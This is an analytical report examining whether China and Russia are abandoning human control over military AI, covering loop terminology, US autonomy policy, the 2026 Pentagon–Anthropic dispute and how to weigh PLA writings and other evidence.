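# Assessing whether China and Russia are abandoning human control over military AI

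## What human control means and who says rivals will give it up

Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence into drones, missiles and the software that helps commanders pick targets. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of the decision to use force must stay with a person. In that debate, American officials often warn that rivals will not accept whatever limits the United States accepts. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gave an early version of this warning in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), predicting that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the United States had to "be prepared for what China is doing". Work was forecasting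 how a type of government would behave, while Michael seemed to be describing something already under way in one country. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Work was introducing the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the American military ahead of China's and Russia's with AI, above all by teaming people with machines. Because the technology came from commercial firms, every country could get it, and he had to explain why the United States would use it better. He argued that regimes that see their own soldiers as the weak link would replace them with machines, while Americans who were used to taking the initiative would get more out of the same technology.

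He called this a hypothesis, then immediately asked, "Why do I know that?" He answered that Soviet planners had conceived of their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network linking sensors to long-range weapons, as a completely automated system. This is a precedent of sorts, but it concerns a design by a state that had ceased to exist 24 years earlier, and it bears more on Russia than on China.

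Work also cited newer evidence in the speech. He said American intelligence suggested that adversaries were "already contemplating this move", meaning the military use of AI and autonomy in general, which the United States was also pursuing. He added that China was investing heavily in robotics, and he quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, on a possible robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations". Gerasimov's remark comes closest to the prediction, but it describes only a possibility. A military that meant to keep people in charge could also make investments like China's.

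Work wanted only people to decide when to use lethal force, but he did not say that Americans kept machines out of military decisions altogether. He pointed with approval to Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically determines which incoming rockets to ignore, and he expected machines to run cyber defense because people are too slow for it.

At a Washington Post event in 2016, reported by NZ Herald, he made a weaker claim and gave a different reason for it. He said authoritarian regimes may find independent weapons attractive because such weapons keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. The United States, he said, "will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". A ruler who wants to make every decision himself has reason to prefer a machine to a colonel, but also to fear a machine that picks targets he did not choose. We cannot tell which concern will prevail just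 from knowing that a regime is authoritarian.

It helps to distinguish three claims about rivals. The claim that they have dropped limits is a report, which can be checked against their weapons, orders and conduct. The claim that they will drop them is a forecast, which needs evidence of intent or a very good reason. The claim that they could is about capability, and it is true of any state with the technology, including the United States. Work made a forecast in 2015 and something closer to a claim about capability in 2016. He did not say either time that China or Russia had already dropped limits.

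By 2022 he was even less sure. He had by then served as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "We don't know how authoritarian countries will view this," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, adding that they might give machines more authority than the West would be comfortable with. He was talking about weapons that set their own objectives, which go further than weapons that work out how to do a task a person has assigned, so he was not quite retracting his 2015 speech. But he was admitting that he didn't know what authoritarian countries would do, after once speaking as if he did. He thought the matter might be worth discussing with rivals, and he most wanted to rule out systems that could order a preemptive or retaliatory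 strike on their own.

States already had a forum for discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. China, Russia and the United States all belong to it. In 2016 its parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which has met in Geneva since 2017. Despite the name, its members are government delegations; campaigners and the Red Cross may speak but take no part in decisions. The group works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a text only if no state formally objects. One delegation can therefore block a text that all the others support, and a delegation can also let a vague text pass without planning to act on it. The group only makes recommendations, and the treaty's parties decide, also by consensus. In October 2022 the United States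 and 69 other countries presented a joint statement to a committee of the UN General Assembly, calling for limits on autonomous weapons and praising the group's work despite a lack of "concrete outcomes", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### One drone, in, on and out of the loop

Much of the argument in Geneva and Washington uses the image of a person and a loop. A soldier might, for example, launch a small attack drone with a camera and an explosive charge to look for tanks across a river.

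With a human *in the loop*, the drone sends back video, and its software may draw a box around something that looks like a tank. The drone can attack only after the soldier approves that particular target.

With a human *on the loop*, the software chooses the tank and starts the dive by itself, while the soldier watches and can call it off. The soldier's ability to stop a mistake depends on how much time they have and how well they can see what is happening. Ten seconds of clear video from one drone gives them a real chance, but they have almost none if they must divide those ten seconds among forty drones.

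With the human *out of the loop*, the soldier can neither approve nor stop the attack after the drone leaves, for example because the enemy has jammed the radio link. The drone searches for a target and hits something that matches a tank. The soldier learns the result later or never. The same drone with the same software could operate in all three modes in one afternoon, depending on a setting and on whether the radio works.

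An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The drone fits that definition whether a human is on the loop or out of it, because in both cases it attacks without waiting for anyone. But even with the human out of the loop, the drone may still be carrying out a fairly exact human decision. Before launch, a commander can restrict it to tanks, on one stretch of riverbank, for the next twenty minutes. This report calls that *bounded delegation*, meaning that a person sets the limits and the machine acts alone within them. *Abandonment* of human control goes much further. It is a policy or settled practice of letting machines decide on force with nobody setting limits or answering for the result.

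Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee human control, because the soldier may simply approve every target the software marks. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, has discussed that sort of problem in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. According to the program's introduction, the genuine risks lie less in killer drones than in generals "over-trusting their dashboards". A person's position in the loop is therefore at best a rough guide to how much control they have.

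### China in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The claim about rivals came up again in early 2026, in a dispute over a $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the only AI model on the military's classified networks. It wanted the contract to bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which in this dispute meant weapons that make the final targeting decision with no human involvement. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to bring AI into the military faster than "adversaries like China". That phrase is Axios' own, and it concerns the speed of adoption, not what limits China keeps.

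The Pentagon also denied wanting to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said so in a February statement carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station. When CBS News asked why the Pentagon would not put the ban in writing, Michael said that the law and Pentagon policy already covered both uses, and that at some level "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Turning to the future and to China, he said the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself.

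Michael gave China as the reason the Pentagon could not promise to keep following a rule it said it already followed. His phrase "what China is doing" is worded as a claim about the present, but it can't be checked because he did not say what China was doing and the outlet reported no example. The outlet took him to mean how adversaries use AI, which covers much more than weapons that attack without approval.

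Michael gave the most detailed version of his views on rivals a week later, after the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In All-In's interview *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he first described what he called a "kill box" in Ukraine. When jamming cuts a drone's link, he said, the drone keeps searching inside the box for the person its operators are after, and both Ukrainians and Russians are starting to use AI for this. A host then said that China already had this ability, probably many times over. Michael answered, "Yeah, they have drone swarms", and explained that Beijing can force its manufacturers to make their drones work together. He said the Chinese were "definitely working on" getting different kinds of drone to coordinate and to avoid all chasing the same target.

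Michael was claiming that China has swarms and that it is developing better coordination between them. He cited no exercise, document or intelligence for either claim, though neither is far-fetched. Neither is about human control, because a swarm can fly in formation, share out its targets and still wait for an officer to approve each strike. His "yeah" may also have been agreement with the host's broader claim, but nothing he said afterwards supports it.

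His kill box remark is different because it describes what armies are doing now with humans out of the loop, and it is his only remark that directly concerns Russia's practice. He gave no cases. He also described Ukraine, which the United States has armed, as doing the same thing, within an area and against a target that people had chosen. If his description is right, both sides are practicing bounded delegation.

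Later in the same interview, he described a warning he had given Anthropic. He said the Chinese were stealing American models and "They're going to unguard rail them and use them against us." This was his clearest forecast. Guardrails here are the restrictions a company builds into a model so that it refuses certain requests. Stripping them out would remove Anthropic's limits, but a Chinese commander might still have to approve each attack, since an army can want both software that never refuses an order and officers who approve every shot. He offered no evidence on whether China would require that approval, and in the interview he gave none for the thefts. A host then said "they're not going to be thoughtful enough", so it would be a mistake to quote that line as the Pentagon's view.

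SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports Michael's hypothetical scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to tell the warhead from its decoys. Michael thought the risk of error acceptable because the target would be a missile in space. In Pirate Wires (2026), he describes a second case, in which a drone swarm descends at night on a base full of sleeping troops. He says Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for such cases but wanted a call each time, which the company has called "patently false". Whoever is right, the scenarios are decent arguments for automating some kinds of American defense, but they are not evidence of how China commands its own weapons.

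SecurityWeek also says the United States wants more autonomy in armed drones and other machines to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". This is the weakest form of the claim and the easiest to accept. It is the reporter's paraphrase, so it should not be recorded as a statement by Michael.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that his company worked with the military because he believed the United States must defend itself from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", according to a transcript on the site Cockatoo. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI is "simply not reliable enough to power" them. Michael told All-In that the Pentagon was "not even close" to launching a fully autonomous system that put civilians at real risk. The two men disagreed less about the state of the technology than their quarrel suggests. If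 they are right, Chinese generals would face the same unreliable software and would also have reasons to hesitate before using it in such weapons.

The courts have since reviewed the designation without having to settle any of this. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of it in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one in September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority gave weight to Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation, which is a concern about a supplier. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

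### Where such a claim can come from

An official who says that China or Russia will give up human control may be reporting an *observation*, something learned by recovering a weapon, reading an order or watching an exercise. Of the remarks above, only Michael's about the kill box could turn out to be based on observation, and only if someone produces the cases.

The claim may instead come from *worst-case planning*, which means preparing for the most harmful thing a rival could do, whether or not it is likely. Work told his audience that the Pentagon built its program around "potential adversary capabilities, not necessarily intentions". That is a reasonable way to write a defense budget, but it is a mistake to then present a planning assumption as a prediction. Work set rivals' intentions aside near the start of his speech but predicted them near the end.

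The claim that a rival will give up human control may also come from *mirror imaging*, the assumption that a rival reasons and chooses as we would. An American analyst might reason that if 90 seconds is too short for an American operator, it is too short for a Chinese one, so China must be automating too. This inference may be correct, but its only evidence is about the United States.

Work's prediction about authoritarian regimes does not fit that last description, because he assumed that autocrats think differently from Americans about their own soldiers. One Soviet design is weak evidence for this theory of how such governments behave. He partly allowed that it might be wrong when he remarked that competition might push these regimes to give their people more initiative. Chinese and Russian military writing, and the weapons the two countries build, can help show whether each government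 distrusts its officers enough to prefer machines, and the answer may differ between the two.

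## Breaking the claim into parts that evidence can test

Donald Trump made a stronger version of the claim than either Work or Michael had when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June 2026. He asserted that America's competitors had already been using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he named no country, weapon or incident.

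Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped run Army Futures Command, was more specific. He told Task & Purpose's Jeff Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. "That's what our adversaries are developing," he said. Such a weapon would attack without anyone's approval. But Coffman generalized from one kind of weapon to the aims of four governments, and an army could build that weapon to guard a fence while keeping officers in charge of everything else. Testing his claim means asking what the weapon does, who in the rival state decided it should do that, and what standard the rival has allegedly failed to meet.

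### Function, level and baseline

The claim about China and Russia is mostly about software *choosing targets*, but people who make it often cite evidence about *navigation* or *terminal guidance*. Navigation software can guide a drone when the enemy is jamming satellite signals, for example by matching the ground below to a stored map, but it doesn't decide whether to use force. Terminal guidance software steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. It matters more than navigation because a bad lock can kill the wrong people, but a person has often chosen the target.

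*Planning* is harder to classify. A decision-support system only sorts information or proposes actions for a person to decide on, but it can influence thousands of strikes. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends putting AI tools into American command centers during real operations, so a Chinese program to do the same would not set China apart. *Nuclear release* needs separate evidence, because a government could let drones pick their own targets and still reserve every nuclear decision for its leader.

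A weapon's official policy, its use in the field and its marketing can also differ. A defense ministry may require an officer to approve every strike, while a brigade that keeps losing its radio links switches its drones to automatic, and the manufacturer advertises a "fully autonomous" product that works poorly. Claims about policy, use and capability therefore each need separate evidence. The brigade's improvisation would count as abandoning human control only if its superiors knew about it and let it continue.

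Whether a state is abandoning human control also depends on what its conduct is compared with. Russia might be giving machines more freedom than it did five years ago. It might be breaking international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions. Or it might be doing things that the United States would not do. A state could loosen its own rules considerably and still obey the law and be stricter than the United States.

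American diplomats sometimes switch between these baselines. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts their argument in Geneva that fixed standards of control would handicap American forces against adversaries who face no such constraints. They also argue that existing law requires human judgment, but that law binds China and Russia too. Perhaps the diplomats mean that those countries would ignore the rules, but that is a prediction about conduct and needs separate evidence.

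### What the United States requires of itself

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and American delegates defend the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the mission. The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents the American wording alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which is no more exact.

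The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. The human judgment it calls for can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. Many people misread the directive on this point. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and others often cite a requirement that "doesn't even exist".

If the soldier in the previous section's example selects a particular formation of tanks and the drone homes in on it, the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous. If the soldier tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a tank model is a general class and not a "specific target group". The Pentagon can build and use both. If the autonomous drone can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask for further input.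 A panel of three senior officials must also approve it before formal development, and a second panel of three must approve it before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy sit on both panels.

Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles, can skip the senior review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Coffman's gun would need the review if it fired at people, but the directive would not forbid it.

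The directive therefore allows weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop. Weapons with a human out of the loop are hard to reconcile with one of the AI principles it also adopts, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. If jamming cut a drone off from its operator, the drone could meet that principle only by stopping itself.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies all this. Officials refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, the outlet still found them "largely unforthcoming" (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Government auditors found that the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts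 by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). This suggests weak oversight, but other officials conduct the weapon reviews, so it doesn't show that any weapon went unreviewed.

### What changed in 2026

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order directly changed the limits that suppliers could write into contracts, which led to the dispute with Anthropic, but it left Directive 3000.09 in place. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023.

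An institution can refuse someone else's rule and keep its own, so a refusal alone doesn't show that it will abandon safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection of Anthropic's terms a "clear sign" that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may turn out to be true of the Pentagon, but American officials make the same unsupported inference when they judge China's intentions by what China won't sign.

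Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a revision might rush testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published any revision by early December. It may be late, or it may have changed its rules out of public view, since Trump also ordered a classified annex. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

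The Pentagon has also reportedly changed its targeting doctrine, which guides how staffs find, select and strike targets. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the department approved a new version in April, giving AI a larger part in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. That would be a major change if true, but it is a company's interpretation of a news report about a document the Pentagon has not released. Such evidence is too weak to support a claim about American doctrine, as it would be for a claim about Chinese doctrine.

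More is known about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and used AI tools to manage the data. They had Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital mission-control platform. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command uses it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven has incorporated Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, and that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations.

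That is decision support, in which software proposes targets and people decide whether to strike them. The worry is that people may decide too little. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers work at once and can prepare targets in advance. According to the Lieber Institute post, Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, though Israel's rules differ from American doctrine. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

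Meanwhile Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission, which is about fielding cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. In Geneva in March, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Neither these facts nor the Iran figures show that people have stopped setting limits on weapons or answering for what the weapons hit, so a Chinese analyst would not be justified in concluding from them that the United States had abandoned human control. The same three kinds of fact about China would be no better evidence that China had abandoned it.

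### Where bounded delegation ends

Bounded delegation and abandonment can look identical at the moment of attack, because in both a drone picks out a vehicle and strikes it while nobody watches. They differ in whether a person exercises judgment beforehand and is accountable afterwards. Under bounded delegation, the commander who sets the drone's limits can check the area for civilians, can decide not to launch, and must answer for the launch. Under abandonment, nobody makes that check or is held responsible for omitting it.

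The distinction also matters legally, because somebody has to weigh the harm to civilians. A commander can do that in advance if the limits make the weapon's behavior reasonably predictable. A limit of twenty minutes over one stretch of riverbank probably makes this possible. "Any military vehicle in the province this month" also specifies a target type, an area and a time, but no commander could foresee who will be near those vehicles three weeks later. There is no agreed number of minutes or square miles at which delegation becomes abandonment. The American directive doesn't set one, since it ties the limits to the commander's intent, which can be very broad. A sensible test is whether the commander can still predict from the limits roughly what the weapon will hit and what it will spare.

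Human approval can also become a formality. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision by a human on the loop fails in realistic conditions because people trust machines too readily and have too little time. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour without reviewing them may exercise less control than one who launches a single drone with tight limits and no radio link. It would therefore be wrong to classify the first case as human control and the second as its abandonment.

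Human control is also harder to assess when software connects many weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If software finds the target, ranks it and assigns a missile to it, the missile itself can be simple, and the person may do no more than click. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update to the existing definitions. Under either approach, an assessment that looked only at the missile could miss where a rival had given up control.

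A malfunction is easier to classify. A drone that strays outside its area and hits a bus has failed, but one such failure does not establish a policy of abandoning human control. If the army learns of ten such cases, changes nothing and holds nobody responsible, it is moving toward abandoning that control, whatever its manuals require.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders rarely see the orders that would settle the matter, so they work from the kinds of evidence below. The people who produce or publish each kind often have a reason to exaggerate or conceal.

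| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who might distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What a military teaches, and which decisions it reserves for people | Whether units obey it or have the weapons it describes | The military, to deter or reassure; foreign analysts who quote only the alarming passages |
| Diplomatic statements | Which rules and definitions a government will defend in public | What its forces do or what its secret orders require | Diplomats who want to restrict rivals more than themselves |
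| Procurement notices | Which functions a military wants to buy, and when | Whether the product arrived or worked, or who must approve its use | Officials who inflate requirements; censors who withhold sensitive notices |
| Test reports | How a system performed under stated conditions | How it copes with jamming and deception, or how units would use it | Developers who choose easy conditions to win funding |
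| Exercise footage | That the equipment exists and moved as shown | Who was controlling it off camera, or how much was scripted | State media, to impress the public and foreign rivals |
| Sales brochures | What a manufacturer thinks customers want | Whether the function works or the home military uses it | Sales staff, who have every reason to promise autonomy |
| Recovered hardware | The sensors, chips, radio links and software in one weapon, and so what it could do | What limits the operator set, unless the settings or logs survive | The side that captured it, to win aid or sanctions |
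| Observed strikes | What the weapon hit, and sometimes how it behaved after losing its link | Whether a person or software chose the target | The attacker, to hide a mistake; the victim, to prove cruelty |

Doctrine and diplomatic statements are evidence mainly about national policy, hardware and strikes are evidence about practice, and a brochure is evidence about a company. A brochure, a test report and a video from the same manufacturer are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they share an origin.

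Evidence is *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. A command to launch tank-recognizing drones with no limit on area or target would be diagnostic of abandonment. Mission logs from many launches without such limits would be too, as would a record of wrongful strikes that commanders knew about and let continue. A Chinese purchase order for those drones is not diagnostic, because an army that sets careful limits would also want them. Failing to find a command to launch without limits is only weak evidence that none exists, since an army that had issued one would probably keep it secret.

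## Reading Chinese military writing on AI and command

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes a great deal about AI, and foreign claims about its intentions often rest on these texts. Their central term is *intelligentized warfare*, meaning war in which AI shapes weapons, command and planning. In 2020 Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and the commission that runs the military, made intelligentization the last of three steps toward a "world-class" force by mid-century. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, explains the steps. *Mechanization* gives the PLA weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. *Informatization* links the weapons and turns what they detect into digital data. *Intelligentization* adds AI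 to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

In an air defense brigade, for example, the first step supplies modern radars and missiles, and the second combines the data from all the radars into one shared picture. In the third, software sorts the contacts in that picture, identifies the threats, and proposes or chooses a missile for each one. The term "intelligentized" covers both proposing and choosing, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether an officer still approves the shot.

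Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most were about the kill chain: detecting and tracking targets, guiding weapons, predicting what an enemy drone will do, advising commanders and coordinating swarms. Fewer dealt with logistics. They found concepts for faster decisions and cooperating swarms in PLA publications, but no evidence of concrete applications. NIDS (2022), a publication of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the larger vision, in which unmanned systems do most of the fighting at the front while people move to the rear, where they set strategy and command campaigns with AI as a partner in their decisions.

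The idea has had official backing for years. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, counts three mentions of intelligentization in Xi's speech to the 2022 party congress. Takagi also writes that the 2017 congress did not mention it, but *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 study by the American research organization CNA, quotes a mention in Xi's 2017 report. China's 2019 defense white paper, quoted in War on the Rocks, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

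Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, when he addressed the Politburo on military modernization. Xinhua's official English account, *Xi Focus* (2026), quotes him as calling for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually establishing an "intelligent military system". A report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies* (2026), has "autonomous" in place of "unmanned", which changes the meaning. In Xinhua's Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi's phrase is *wuren zhineng jishu*. *Wuren* means only that nobody is on board, and a pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned aircraft for its entire mission. The usual Chinese word for "autonomous", *zizhu*, does not appear in the sentence. Xi certainly wants the PLA to use more drones and more AI, but the word "autonomous" comes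 from the newspaper's paraphrase and is not evidence that he called for autonomous weapons.

### Ranking the texts

A sentence from Xi and a sentence from a brigade officer can both reach American readers as "China says". They differ enormously in authority.

Xi's speeches rank highest because everyone in the PLA has to act on them, but they are also the least specific. Xinhua's two accounts of the July speech include nothing about who should decide to use force.

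The PLA keeps secret the combat regulations that bind its units, so outsiders studying official doctrine and policy have to rely on white papers and the defense ministry's public statements. In March 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, as Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported. That is a clear official statement, but he did not say which systems are relevant. He was also answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI, which gave him an obvious reason to make China look more restrained than the United States.

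Textbooks carry less weight than policy because they teach officers how to think about war rather than giving them orders. This applies even to the best known, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, written at the PLA's National Defense University. On its *ITOW* page for the English translation, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute calls the book a "capstone document" on Chinese strategy. The institute also warns that it produced the translation by machine, which is a good reason not to base an argument on a single English word.

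*PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces. Its editors check that what it prints fits the party's and the military's positions. But its theory pages also carry signed articles in which officers and scholars try out ideas, and these have less authority than an editorial in the newspaper's own name. Articles by individuals in technical and academic journals have the least authority. Many are engineering papers on problems such as keeping a swarm in formation, written by people who have no say in who may open fire.

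The texts with the most authority tend to have the least detail, so readers can easily take a vivid detail from a junior author and attribute it to the state. For example, Wang and colleagues quote a *PLA Daily* article of 23 January 2025 by Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, about a system that ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Quoted in a speech in Washington, that phrase would sound like an admission that China is handing the decision to kill to machines.

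Gao and Chen described what they called an order-dispatch model, which works like a taxi app. A decision-support system takes a list of targets, compares the available weapons and assigns each target to the most suitable one. The autonomy they describe is mostly in matching weapons to targets already on the list. It is unclear from the quoted passage who or what puts targets on the list, or whether an officer approves the match before anything fires. "Closing the kill chain" could include firing without approval, which is a reason for concern. But the idea comes from two brigade officers, and RAND's researchers say they cannot accurately assess the relative importance of the journal articles they reviewed.

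Two days earlier, the same newspaper column had carried an article co-written by a far more senior figure, Hu Xiaofeng, a National Defense University professor who held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) asks whether people could give artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, the authority to fire. Rong Ming and Hu wrote that withholding this authority would make such an AI much less valuable as a deterrent, but granting it would give machines the power of life and death. They left the question for "deep consideration", though they concluded that AI "must remain subject to human control".

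Reading only one of these articles would give the wrong idea of what *PLA Daily* prints. Hu is more senior, but his article still isn't policy, so quoting him as proof that China has ruled out autonomous weapons would be just as misleading.

Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) makes this sort of mistake with the 2020 textbook. It treats the book as codified doctrine and asserts that Beijing faces fewer ethical limits than Washington and so can deploy AI faster and with more risk. For that comparison, it cites a summary of NATO's AI strategy, which sets out how NATO intends to use AI. Mayer also writes that the PLA does not frame artificial general intelligence as an ethical dilemma, but Rong and Hu had framed it as one nine months earlier in the PLA's own newspaper.

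### Counting what PLA Daily prints

One signed article is weak evidence about an institution, but the evidence is much stronger if editors who answer to the Central Military Commission print the same position under many different names for eight years. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, set out to measure this in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

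He searched the full text of each article for Chinese terms and for combinations of terms that appeared close together. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander, rather than a machine, the final decision or responsibility for it. Typical wording was "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility". Neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles into categories.

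| *PLA Daily* articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| affirm the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

The share of articles mentioning AI that also affirm the commander's authority rose from 4.7 percent in 2018 to 6.1 percent in 2025. If the PLA had been preparing its officers to hand decisions to machines, we would expect that share to fall as enthusiasm for AI grew.

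The rise is less impressive when compared with the number of articles linking AI to command, which Lim also reports roughly tripled over the same period. These articles are the fairer baseline because an article about AI in warehouses would not be expected to mention the commander's final authority. Affirmations grew only slightly faster than these articles, and since "roughly tripled" is a rounded figure, they may not have grown faster at all. It is safer to conclude that *PLA Daily* has kept insisting on human command than that it has become more insistent.

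Lim says the counts show how often *PLA Daily* frames an issue in a certain way, and are no substitute for a close reading of each article. They also can't show what officers privately believe, because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization. He treats them as evidence of "institutional commitment", meaning a position that the PLA has repeatedly authorized and has not revised, but not as evidence that the institution is sincere.

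A keyword search can also miscount articles in ways the totals don't show. Lim's search phrases included "human-in-the-loop", which an article explaining American policy might contain without recommending anything to the PLA. He reports that the opposite view, that AI can stand in for commanders, gets "almost no support" in the newspaper, but he gives no count for it. A count would help readers interpret the 153 affirmations, which would be weaker evidence of consensus beside sixty dissenting articles than beside three.

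The counts are nevertheless fairly strong evidence of the PLA's declared position, because the newspaper's readers are mostly serving soldiers and police, so the articles aren't just meant to reassure foreigners. They are much weaker evidence of practice, because an army that planned to let its drones choose their own targets could still publish articles praising commanders' wisdom.

### How far down the commander's authority reaches

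A writer who says "the commander decides" may still accept weapons firing without a person approving every shot. CNA's researchers reviewed 52 Chinese articles and found that most writers kept humans in command but expected them to have only limited control at the tactical level, where individual weapons find and hit their targets. A minority expected full autonomy.

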